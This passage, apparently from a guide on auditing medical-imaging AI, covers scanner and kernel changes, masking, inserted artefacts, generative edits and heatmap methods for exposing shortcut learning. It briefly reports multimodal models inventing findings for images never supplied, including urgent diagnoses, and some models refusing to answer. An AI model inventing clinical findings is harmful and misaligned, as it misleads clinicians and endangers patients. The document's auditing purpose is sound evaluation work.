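The published precedents for this design tested human readers. *Effect of image processing version on detection of non-calcification cancers* (Warren, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) studied how processing affected expert readers, using images of 190 patients. Health Imaging's *Standard image processing offers optimal calcification detection in digital mammography* describes a study of 270 pairs of breast images, each processed in three ways. The readers' score for finding and locating lesions was 0.65 with standard processing, 0.63 with a low-contrast version and 0.61 with a film-like version.

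Radiologists' results on both versions of an image would be a useful control for an AI test. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* that tumours generally have fuzzy edges and benign structures sharp ones, and that sharpening or blurring can make the two look more alike. Processing can also make harmless areas resemble small calcifications. It can therefore change the visible signs of disease even though the patient's disease is the same. If radiologists also do worse on the new version, the processing may have hidden or imitated signs of disease, and the fault doesn't lie only with the AI.

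The main obstacle is that hospitals rarely keep raw mammograms. Mackenzie and colleagues also warn that a hospital sometimes can't reverse a software upgrade. A hospital that expects an upgrade should save a set of raw images and their processed versions beforehand, and ask the manufacturer whether the new software can process the old raw files.

### One tissue slide, two scanners

Pathology offers some of the cleanest pairs, because the tissue on a glass slide doesn't change between scans. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* evaluates a tool that looks for microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer. The researchers scanned the same slides on two devices. The AUC was 0.88 on both, and the scores had a correlation of 0.98 and an average difference of 0.01, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.09. Two other machine-learning approaches were less consistent,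 with correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 between the scanners.

The correlation can be high and the AUC unchanged even when every score has shifted by the same amount. The average difference between paired scores shows this shift. An auditor also needs the number of slides whose result changed, because even a small difference can move a nearby score across the threshold.

Repeat scans on one device show how much variation to expect without a change of scanner. In *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, R² between repeat scans on the same device was above 0.99 for all four types of scanner. Between different types it varied more but stayed above 0.94. *Association of artificial intelligence-powered and manual quantification of programmed death-ligand 1 (PD-L1)* evaluated software that measures a protein on tumour cells. The team scanned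 six slides ten times on each of two scanners and found no significant variation between scanners, days or times of day. Twenty scans per slide measure scanner noise well, but six slides cover few of the tissue appearances a hospital will meet.

Larger tests are feasible. The protocol *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* describes a plan to test a prostate biopsy system on 287 slides scanned on five devices and 503 slides scanned on two. For each pair of scanners, the researchers intend to report the share of slides on which the system's results differ, the figure a buyer most needs.

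### A phantom on every machine

A *phantom* is an artificial object that hospitals use to check imaging equipment. Staff can image it as often as they like without needing a patient, and medical physicists already do this routinely. Mackenzie and colleagues followed the records of a department that tests each mammography machine about every six months and keeps the phantom images. In one case, images of the same phantom on the same Fujifilm machine had visibly higher contrast five months later, after a change in software and processing settings. The X-ray settings were nearly the same, so the team attributed the difference to the processing.

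Phantoms can also help a hospital find comparable settings on different machines. Jordan and Misseldine (2025), in *Quantitative CT reconstruction kernel harmonization for multi‐site lung cancer screening*, used them to measure sharpness and noise for the kernels of six CT scanner models from three manufacturers, and to find kernels that match. With a phantom, the correct measurement is also known. *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on volumetric accuracy and image quality* reports larger volume errors for artificial nodules in a chest phantom with a lung kernel than with a soft-tissue kernel at every radiation dose tested.

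But a phantom can't show how often a product misses disease or raises false alarms in patients. The mammography phantom doesn't closely resemble a breast, and the machine's software may process it differently from real tissue. An AI model trained on patients may also give it a meaningless score, so a change in that score could reflect only the model's instability on unfamiliar images. Phantoms of the same type also differ from one another, so staff should use the same phantom on every machine.

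A phantom test can also miss the part of the task where the product fails. Mao and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested two detection products on 266 artificial lung nodules and found no significant difference in detection between three kernels. They also found this in their own patient scans, but the kernel changed how the software classified the nodules it had found. A hospital can best use phantoms to detect changes in the images, and then test the product on paired images from patients.

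### What the direction of the shift suggests

In the ink study, marked lesions received higher melanoma scores and false alarms rose sharply. This one-way shift is expected of a learned proxy, while scatter is more typical of fragility. The melanomas add little to this evidence because the product had already flagged 22 of the 23 without ink.

A consistent rise in scores could have other causes. Some melanomas contain blue areas, so a network might respond to violet ink as it does to those areas, even if its training data included no marked lesions. Unfamiliar marks of any kind might also raise this network's scores.

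In the CT example, changing the kernel could shift many of AVIEW's results in the same direction even if the training data contained no link between kernel and disease. AVIEW uses fixed density limits to outline the solid part of a nodule, and it relies partly on brightness to classify nodules. The kernel affects both measurements. *The Impact of CT Reconstruction Parameters on Emphysema Index Quantification* gives average densities of −1,045.5 and −1,042.5 Hounsfield units, the standard CT scale, for two high-resolution kernels, and −998.0 and −990.0 for two standard kernels. The study doesn't explain the Tianjin result itself, because densities were lower with the high-resolution kernels, whereas AVIEW mistook nodules for denser, calcified ones.

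Scattered changes don't rule out a learned proxy either. A model may have learned to associate a certain scanner with disease in older patients and with health in younger ones. Switching scanners would then raise some scores and lower others, and the average change could be close to zero. An auditor who thought to split the pairs by age would see the pattern.

A control mark can help explain why ink raises a model's scores. A clinic could photograph the same moles with violet ink and with a green ink that surgeons don't use. If both inks raised the scores equally, it would be more likely that the model responds to unfamiliar marks in general. If only the violet ink did, the model might have learned a link between violet ink and melanoma in training, or it might be responding to the ink as it does to the blue of a melanoma. The clinic would need the vendor's count of inked melanomas and inked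 moles in the training data to tell which.

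## Masking, inserting and generating image content

An auditor can also alter a copy of a stored image and submit it alongside the original. This needs no second recording, and it allows comparisons with images that no clinic could record, such as a chest without lungs. However, an altered image may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so a change in the output may only reflect the model's fragility to unfamiliar images. Covering part of an image is the crudest alteration. Pasting in a single artefact changes the image less, and a generative model can produce images that radiologists accept as real.

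### Covering the lungs

If a network detects lung disease from the lungs, it should do little better than chance when they are hidden. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection from a Spanish hospital. Using computer-drawn outlines of the lungs, the team made four altered versions of each image:

- without the lungs, cut out along their outline
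- without a whole rectangle around the lungs
- with only the lungs
- with only the rectangle around the lungs

The team trained separate networks on the full images and on each altered version to detect five conditions. For fluid around the lungs, every network had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 when tested on the kind of image it was trained on. Even with the whole rectangle removed, the lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model using only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were using information beyond these traits.

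Some of the information outside the lungs is legitimate, because an enlarged heart shows between them and fluid can lie beyond their outline. To see how much a doctor could still recognise, the team asked a radiology resident to read 75 of the images. In those without lungs, he found two of the 35 instances of the five conditions, one of them an enlarged heart. However, he also found the full images difficult, partly because he didn't know the direction of the beam.

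A buyer can't retrain the vendor's network on masked images but can run the finished product on them. The closest parallel in the study is the network that was trained on full images and then tested on masked ones. For all five conditions, this network performed better on images with the lungs masked out than on images showing only the lungs. On the lung-only images, its AUC was near or below 0.5 for three of the conditions.

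The network may have done poorly on isolated lungs partly because the images were unusual. Its internal values for full images were less similar to those for isolated lungs (0.76, where 1 is the maximum) than to those for images without lungs (0.90). The good result without lungs is harder to explain this way, because unusual images alone would not cause a network to rank diseased patients above healthy ones. When the team enlarged the mask, the AUC for most conditions fell sharply only once the mask hid most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above chance until the mask hid the whole image.

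The AUC on masked images also depends on the hospital's own patients. If scanner and disease are unrelated there, a product that relies on the scanner will have an AUC of 0.5 with the lungs covered and will appear sound. The hospital can instead compare the average scores of masked images from different scanners, which requires no diagnoses. Because the lungs are hidden, a difference can't come from visible lung disease, but it may come from other anatomy or from how each scanner's images interact with the mask.

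### A proxy inside the organ

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, taken with three cameras. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. To detect it, doctors compare the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, the hollow at the disc's centre.

| Images for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
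| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Without the disc | 0.58 |
| Without the rectangle | 0.44 |

A sound model would produce roughly this pattern, with results near chance once the disc is gone. The team then tested whether the size of the disc mattered. The sign of glaucoma is the size of the cup relative to the disc, not the size of the disc alone. They enlarged the masks in only the glaucoma images or only the healthy images and measured the AUC again. For the network trained on discs alone, the AUC reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there. The network trained without discs also separated the groups better when the glaucoma images had moderately larger holes.

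The first set of AUCs did not reveal this because masking can only separate features that appear in different parts of the image. The size of the disc and the size of its cup appear in the same part, so each mask either kept both or removed both. Even a hole in place of the disc shows how large the disc was.

Enlarging the mask is an imperfect way to change the disc's apparent size, because it also reveals or hides some of the surrounding retina. The networks in this test had also trained on masked images, where the edge of the mask is easy to see, so a product trained on full photographs might respond less. Disc size is still a plausible proxy, because doctors also tend to mistake large healthy discs for glaucoma, and typical disc size varies between populations.

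### Withholding the image altogether

Multimodal models accept text along with an image, such as a question or a patient's history. An auditor can remove the image and see how well the model answers from the text alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six sets of test questions, three of them medical. The models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and the medical sets were among the easiest to answer without images.

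A model can score well on a medical image test using only the text of the questions. Researchers trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, without any of the images. On questions it had not trained on, it scored higher than the leading multimodal models and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. A vendor's high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that its product reads X-rays.

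Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tried to rule out questions that need no image. They compared scores on diagnostic quizzes from two medical journals, then selected 175 questions from the *NEJM* quiz that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the picture. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* quiz | 86.6% | 82.9% |
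| *NEJM* quiz | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 175 *NEJM* questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |

Guessing among five options would give 20% on the last set. The answer options appear to explain much of the excess over chance. When the team replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%. GPT-5 may have memorised the published questions, or some combinations of options may make the right one easier to guess. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) checks for this by also testing models on the answer options without the question or image.

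The drop in accuracy is an imperfect measure of how much a model uses the image, because it also depends on how the model responds when the image is missing. Without the images, GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions because it usually refused to answer. The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out.

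Totals can also hide changes in individual answers, as in the paired tests on scanners and inks. *JMed48k* (2026), which covers Japanese licensing exams, therefore counts the questions a model gets right only with the image (p₁₀) and those it gets right only without it (p₀₁):

Net effect of the image = p₁₀ − p₀₁

In one of its comparisons, removing the image changed whether the answer was correct on 16.3% of the questions, although gains and losses almost cancelled out.

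A hospital should try at least one request with a missing image, partly because a product that invents findings could return a diagnosis when an upload fails. All the leading models that Asadi and colleagues tested often described images that nobody had supplied, and some of the invented findings were urgent, such as melanoma.

### Swapping the image or covering the finding

A more informative test keeps the question and changes the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight freely downloadable systems, including two text-only controls, yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, who had either the same label for that finding or the opposite one. A system that reads the finding from the image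 should keep its answer when the label is the same and change it when the label is the opposite.

| System | Correct answers changed, opposite label | Correct answers changed, same label | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO, image only | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
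| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The difference for Gemma is slightly smaller than its two percentages imply because it counts only questions that Gemma answered under both swaps. Mistral's answers changed, but hardly more often when the label changed than when it stayed the same. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. One of the text-only controls outscored both on the full set of questions.

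A large difference shows that a system uses the image, but not necessarily signs of the disease. X-rays with opposite labels also tend to differ in other things that accompany the disease, such as a chest drain or the use of a portable machine, and a system that relies on these will seem to follow the label. In the team's own check, the differences for the top four systems in the table ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 points, instead of 22.7 to 41.8, when both replacement X-rays had the same beam direction as the original. Part of the apparent skill may therefore have come from recognising the beam direction, although the questions in this check may also have differed in other ways.

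The team also blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 33.5% of MedGemma-1.5's correct answers, which suggests that the model used that area. Because a black rectangle may disturb a model wherever it lies, the team also tried one of the same size elsewhere. It changed 5.6% of the answers when placed in a corner of the image and 15.3% when placed in a comparable part of the chest, usually the mirror image of the marked area. The chest placement is the better control, and using it reduces the estimated effect of hiding the finding from about 28 percentage points to 18.

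The RAD-DINO classifier was the most accurate system on questions about findings, yet hiding the finding changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. It may rely on proxies elsewhere in the image or on legitimate signs outside the marked area. In some cases, the rectangle used to hide the finding may also reveal the answer. Hiding an enlarged heart changed just 1% of the classifier's answers, and a rectangle drawn around an enlarged heart is itself large, like the hole left by masking a large optic disc.

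An auditor can break these results down by how the image was taken. Hiding the finding changed 72.1% of Gemma's correct answers on X-rays taken from back to front, the usual method for patients who can stand, but 21.0% on those taken from front to back, as at the bedside. Gemma may rely more on general signs of severe illness in bedside images. However, the comparison does not adjust for the different mix of findings in the two groups.

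### Scale bars on skin images

Inserting an artefact is closer to clinical reality than removing an organ, because the altered image may resemble one that a clinic could have taken. Many skin cameras add a scale bar, whose design depends on the manufacturer. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues tested whether these bars affect Moleanalyzer-Pro, the same product line as in the surgical ink study. They took images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas without scale bars and digitally added six bars from different manufacturers to each image, one at a time. Including the originals, this made 910 images.

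Without a bar, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%, so it wrongly flagged 13 of the 107 moles. None of the bars changed the sensitivity significantly, but four of them lowered the specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. These figures must be the resulting specificities rather than the sizes of the falls, although the abstract's wording allows either reading, because all four falls were statistically significant and a fall of zero could not be. With the least harmful of the four bars, the classifier flagged 60 of the moles, and with the worst it flagged all 107.

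Only two of the scale bars lowered the AUC significantly, to 0.520 in the worse case. At least two others must have caused many false alarms without clearly harming the classifier's ability to rank melanomas above moles. A different threshold might correct for these, but only if every image had the same bar. A clinic with cameras from several manufacturers would need a threshold for each. Winkler and colleagues recommend leaving scale bars out of images meant for the classifier unless the software can counteract them.

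Digital insertion keeps lighting, angle and focus exactly the same, unlike photographing a mole twice as in the ink study, and makes many variants easy to test. Here, two of the six bars had no significant effect on specificity, so the classifier wasn't reacting equally to anything unfamiliar. It may have learned to associate certain bars with melanoma, which could have happened if the clinics that supplied most of the melanomas used certain cameras. But the bars may also differ in size, position or contrast, and a conspicuous one could affect the classifier's output without any such association.

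A clinic can run the same test on its own images, using the bar from its own camera. A plain strip of the same size and brightness, pasted in the same place, can serve as a control, like the green ink on moles. The clinic should also check that the bar doesn't cover part of the lesion, because that would change the visible disease as well as the artefact. The same approach works for side markers and text labels on X-rays.

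### Adding a disease with RoentMod

Some features are too complex to paste in. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, present a tool that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray and leaves the rest of the image largely as it was. The result is a counterfactual image. RoentMod combines RoentGen, a generative model trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital, with a public method for editing photographs. It works as follows:

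1. The user supplies an X-ray and a short description, such as "right pleural effusion" (fluid around the right lung).
2. The software adds random noise to the image. A setting called strength controls how far the edit can depart from the original, from 0 for no change to 1 for the maximum. The team used 0.4.
3. The generative model removes the noise step by step, steering the image towards the description.

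The model fills in what the noise has hidden so that the image shows the requested disease. Enough of the original remains to preserve most of the patient's anatomy.

To check the edits, the team took 100 X-rays without any finding and made eight versions of each, one per condition. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 of these 800 images without knowing the descriptions. They judged 93% to be realistic. For six of the eight conditions, they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of the images. The rates for emphysema and lung nodules were 76% and 70%, so the team dropped both from the later tests. The readers received no real X-rays for comparison, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge, so it's unclear how many real images they would have called artificial.

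The edits also change more than the requested disease. On one standard measure of image difference, edited images of fluid around the lung were 157 points from their originals. When real patients developed this condition within two years, their new X-rays were 142 points from their earlier ones, and X-rays of different people were 203 points apart. Other measures favoured the edits more. But two X-rays taken up to two years apart can differ in positioning and exposure as well as disease, so changing an image no more than this is a modest requirement for edits used in a paired test.

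The team then tested four models whose weights are public. They added one condition to X-rays without findings and recorded how the scores for the other conditions changed. Since the models use different scales, the team converted each score to a percentile of that model's scores on the whole collection and reported the median change.

| Model | Change in scores for conditions that the team had not requested |
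|---|---|
| TorchXRayVision, trained on several collections | Large rises after adding a lung mass, fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs |
| TorchXRayVision, trained on one collection | Smaller rises |
| ElixrB (Google) | Rises for every condition; 58 to 75 percentile points for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs |
| Ark+ | Smallest rises overall, but a lung mass raised every other score by 20 to 58 points |

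Cooke and colleagues conclude that all four models probably use one disease as a shortcut for another. In the training data, patients with one serious finding were more likely to have others, so a model could learn to raise all its scores for anyone who looked ill.

However, the scores may also have risen because the edits added other diseases. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most other conditions and in 92% of those for fluid in the lungs. A higher score for an enlarged heart is correct on such an image.

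The size of this problem depends on how often the extra disease appears. If it appears in 40 of 100 edited images, a sound model will raise its score for that disease on those 40 and barely change it on the other 60, so the median change will be small. An unrequested enlarged heart could therefore fully explain a large median rise in the enlarged-heart score after edits that add fluid in the lungs, but probably not after edits that add a hernia. It also doesn't directly explain why scores for other diseases rose, unless the edits added those diseases too or the models treat an enlarged heart as a sign of them.

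Editing may also leave traces in the images. Both ElixrB and Ark+ tended to report fluid in the lungs whichever disease the team had added. They may be relying on a shortcut, but the same thing would happen if RoentMod left a slight haze on every image. These two models take larger images than the other two (1,024 pixels versus 224), so they may pick up finer traces. Cooke and colleagues warn that edits may contain changes invisible to human readers.

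A hospital that uses such a tool should have a radiologist label every edited image and separately analyse the ones in which only the requested disease appeared. It could also choose an editor that confines changes to a marked area. RadEdit, which Cooke and colleagues describe, works this way, but someone has to mark the area on each image.

### Letting the classifier guide the edit

With RoentMod, the auditor has to decide in advance what to change. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) instead used a generative model to alter each image until the classifier's output changed, and dermatologists then described what was different. The audit covered five classifiers, some from consumer apps, that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking lesions. The classifiers responded to pigment patterns in the lesion,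 which dermatologists use too, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

This approach can reveal a proxy that nobody suspected, which masking and insertion rarely do. A buyer with only query access probably can't use it, because the generative model has to learn which changes move the classifier's output, normally from the classifier's gradients. The team's public release, *Dermatology AI audit* (2023), contains the weights of the generative models and of a retrained version of one classifier, so the team had internal access to at least that classifier. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, also presents the method mainly as a way for developers to find and correct faults.

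*Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses a classifier's gradients to edit eye images. The software adds noise to an image and then removes it in small steps. At each step, the generative model makes the image look more natural, the classifier's gradients push it towards "diseased" or "healthy", and a penalty keeps it close to the original. Experts couldn't tell the resulting photographs from real ones, but they identified generated OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section, more often than expected by chance. An editing method that passes a realism check on one kind of image may therefore fail it on another.

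A clinic without access to a commercial product's gradients could still test the product with images made using another classifier. For example, if images altered using a public skin classifier also change the product's output, the two models may rely on the same features. If the output doesn't change, the product may still rely on other features.

### Sham edits, rejected files and scanner style

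To separate the effect of a feature from the effect of editing, an auditor can use a *sham edit*, which passes the image through the same software without adding the feature. For a pasted scale bar, this means opening and saving the file with the same settings. For a generative tool, it means running the edit with a description of a normal chest. The comparison then becomes

Effect of the feature = score after the real edit − score after the sham edit

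Suppose a product scores an original image at 0.30, a sham-edited copy without the added feature at 0.38, and a copy with the feature at 0.45. Editing accounts for 0.08 of the 0.15 difference between the first and last scores, leaving 0.07 for the feature. With a generative tool, the sham edit should use the same strength setting as the real edit and, where possible, the same random noise.

Very unnatural images are of little use, even with a control. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat, the RAD-DINO classifier answered "yes" to 84% of the questions about chest findings, while three of the multimodal models answered only "no" when they answered at all. Neither result reveals much about how these systems interpret chest X-rays.

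Some systems refuse altered images. Gemma declined to answer most of the questions about the cat, usually on the grounds that the picture showed no chest. A commercial product may also reject a file because its header is missing or doesn't match the image. An auditor can reduce this risk by writing the altered pixels back into a copy of the original medical file instead of exporting an ordinary picture. The auditor should count refusals separately, because they can change the result. When Lotfinia and colleagues hid the finding, 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers changed, or 33.2% if refusals counted as changes. Before signing a contract, a hospital can ask the vendor for a test installation that accepts edited files.

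For many audits, the most useful tool would be an editor that changes how the scanner makes an image look without changing the signs of disease. RoentMod instead changes the signs of disease and leaves the scanner's effects alone. The generative model by Stammel and colleagues imitates other scanners well enough to help estimate average performance on outside data, but a paired test also needs the edit to be accurate for each patient. Ilanchezian and colleagues note that GANs, an older type of generative model, tend to mix up patient traits with camera type, image quality and lighting, so an edit meant to change only the camera's effects could also change patient traits in the image.

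A hospital could validate a scanner editor with real pairs of images from the same patients. For CT, it could reconstruct each scan with a soft and a sharp kernel, use the editor to turn the soft version into a sharp one, and run both sharp versions through the product. If the scores agree closely for each patient, the editor is good enough for that product and that pair of kernels. An editor that converts ordinary X-rays between two machines is harder to validate, because collecting real pairs would expose patients to extra radiation.

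## Heatmaps and the model's internal features

Pasting a scale bar into an image tests only a feature the auditor has already thought of. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that seem to have affected the model's output most, so it might point to a proxy that nobody suspected. With internal access, an auditor can also check whether the values inside the network contain information about the scanner or the hospital.

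### How heatmaps are made

One family of maps uses gradients. For each pixel xᵢ, the software calculates

Importance of pixel i = |∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ|

A gradient heatmap shows how quickly the model's score changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. The calculation works backwards through the network's layers, so it requires the weights. It also measures only the effect of tiny changes. If a hospital label in the image has already pushed the score close to 1, small changes to the label's pixels barely change the score, and the label may appear dark on the map.

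An occlusion map uses larger changes. The software covers one region of the image, submits the result to the model, and moves on to the next region:

Importance of region r = f(x) − f(x with r covered)

If an X-ray scores 0.80 as it is and 0.35 with the hospital label covered, the label's importance is 0.45.

| Map | What the software calculates | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score for each pixel | Internal |
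| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over several noisy copies of the image | Internal |
| Integrated gradients | Sum of the gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one | Internal |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient that keeps only positive signals as it passes back through the layers | Internal |
| Grad-CAM | Activity in a late layer, weighted by its gradients | Internal |
| Occlusion | Change in the score after covering one region | Scores |
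| LIME and SHAP | Contribution of each region, estimated by hiding many combinations of regions | Scores |

The combinations matter when an image contains the same clue twice. Suppose an X-ray has the hospital's label in two corners, and the model's score is 0.9 if either label is visible and 0.2 if neither is. Covering one label at a time doesn't change the score, so an occlusion map highlights neither. SHAP averages each label's contribution over the possible combinations. Each label adds 0.7 when the other is covered and 0 when the other is visible, so SHAP gives each one (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35.

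Occlusion is slow because it covers one square of the image at a time and queries the model after each change. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 squares of 16 by 16, so one map needs 197 queries, including one for the uncovered image. At ten seconds per image, that would take about half an hour. If the product returns only yes or no, the map shows only the squares that change the answer when covered. Covering a square can also change the output simply because the covered area looks strange, as in the masking tests.

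### The map on the vendor's screen

Some products display a heatmap next to their result. The buyer usually can't reproduce it, because they lack the model's weights and may not know which method, layer or smoothing the vendor chose. The coloured area may come from a separate network that outlines suspicious regions, in which case it wouldn't show what determined the score.

A correctly calculated map can also be uninformative. Cooke and colleagues point to studies in which heatmaps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Such a map mostly traces edges in the image. Casper and colleagues cite work showing that adversaries can exploit some explanation methods to give misleading reasons for harmful decisions.

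The buyer can still treat the vendor's heatmap as a suggestion of what the model relies on, and test it by querying the model. If covering the highlighted area changes the score no more than covering a similar area elsewhere, the heatmap is a poor guide to what the model relies on.

In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) treat a heatmap as a measurement and reserve the word "explanation" for a description that predicts the model's output on new images. They tested such a description for a public model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using microscope images. Earlier analyses had suggested that well-organised tissue and immune cells lower the risk score, and that tumour cells mixed with fat raise it. They moved the model's field of view slightly across the slide to gradually take in one of these features. Fat raised the score as expected,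 but so did healthy glands. Immune cells raised it in the published example but lowered it in many other places.

This test needs only the model's scores, and every input is real tissue. The examples were hand-picked, though, so they can disprove a general claim about the model but can't show how often it fails.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Researchers can check an explanation method by planting a proxy in a model and seeing whether the method reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty.

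The team then confirmed that each planted flaw had worked. It called a model flawed if adding the artefact moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the linked class, and sound if this happened to fewer than 10%. They made heatmaps with four gradient methods and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On their scale of similarity, 1 means identical, and two random images score close to 0. The average results for images with the tag were:

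| Method | Hand, flawed model | Hand, sound model | Knee, flawed model | Knee, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The maps of the flawed models highlighted the tag, but the maps of models that ignored the tag also highlighted it, to a lesser degree. With the plain gradient on dog photographs, the sound model's maps matched the ideal slightly better than the flawed model's (0.76 against 0.71). An auditor who has only the vendor's model has no sound version to compare it with, so a highlighted tag is a reason to run a paired test, not a finding in itself. None of the four methods reliably revealed a reliance on background blur.

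Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which works with concepts instead of pixels and needs access to the model's internal values. The auditor supplies example images with and without a concept, such as a hospital tag, and the software finds the direction in those values that separates the two sets. It then counts how often a step in that direction raises the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the auditor tested for them and gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it missed the blur.

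Their third method ranks the training images that most influenced a prediction, so a buyer without those images can't use it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a newer method that highlights the influential parts of training images, but it also requires access to those images.

In a separate study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned half of the groups about possible proxies. The median ratings were:

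| Explanation shown | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made participants less enthusiastic about the flawed model, but only those who were given both TCAV and a warning rejected it. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Radiologists looking at X-rays might notice more, or they might be too used to hospital tags to notice them.

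### When SHAP found the tag

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more hopeful result. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and added one of three artefacts to the diseased training images: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area at the bottom. The artefact appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of those images. The test images had the same artefact in the same proportion, so the AUC rose with the contamination and did not reveal the problem.

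For each explanation method, the team measured the share of the artefact's pixels that ranked among the map's 10% most important. They used only images whose result changed when they added the artefact, up to 100 per test. They also checked whether the map changed along with the result.

SHAP did best among the five methods that work on an existing model. It was very good at finding the tag but had difficulty finding the bright lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one of the regions that SHAP hides, while a line crosses many. The gradient methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training data had contained the artefact, which is consistent with the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. Attri-Net, a network designed to produce its own explanations, had the most balanced results, but a buyer can't turn the vendor's model into an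 Attri-Net.

SHAP's success is useful to hospitals because the method needs only the model's scores. The result also fits better with the earlier study than the two titles suggest. Sun and colleagues examined images that contained the artefact, while Adebayo and colleagues also considered an auditor who sees only clean images, which contain no tag for a heatmap to highlight.

If the auditor already suspects a proxy, a heatmap adds little, because the auditor can cover or insert the feature and measure the effect on the score directly. If nobody suspects the proxy, a SHAP map may reveal a compact, visible artefact such as a label, but only if the auditor looks at images that contain it. The map is much less likely to reveal blur, noise or image texture, including the change in sharpness at Aberdeen, because these have no particular place in the image.

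Both experiments are several years old and used networks that are fairly small by current standards. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the more pessimistic conclusion. It proposed a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the proxy is unknown, and argued that some may work. More recent research has tried to summarise many maps together. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up importance by meaningful image regions, because a proxy that changes position is hard to notice in single maps. Its tables revealed some shortcuts that barely affected accuracy.

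Another approach, SpRAy, groups similar heatmaps so that an unusual strategy used by the model shows up as a cluster. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance, where very few images lack the usual link between proxy and disease. Models are also most likely to learn a shortcut when the imbalance is severe.

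### Comparing three models with OSCAR

A patient's sex affects an X-ray in ways that a viewer can't easily see on a heatmap. OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, presented in December 2025, therefore compares heatmaps numerically across three models. In the chest X-ray experiment, these were:

| Model | Predicts | Training data |
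|---|---|---|
| Test model, the one under audit | Fluid around the lung | 9,950 images of women with fluid or men without it, and 50 of the reverse |
| Baseline model | Fluid around the lung | 2,500 images for each combination of sex and disease |
| Attribute model | Sex | The same 10,000 images as the baseline |

The method has four steps:

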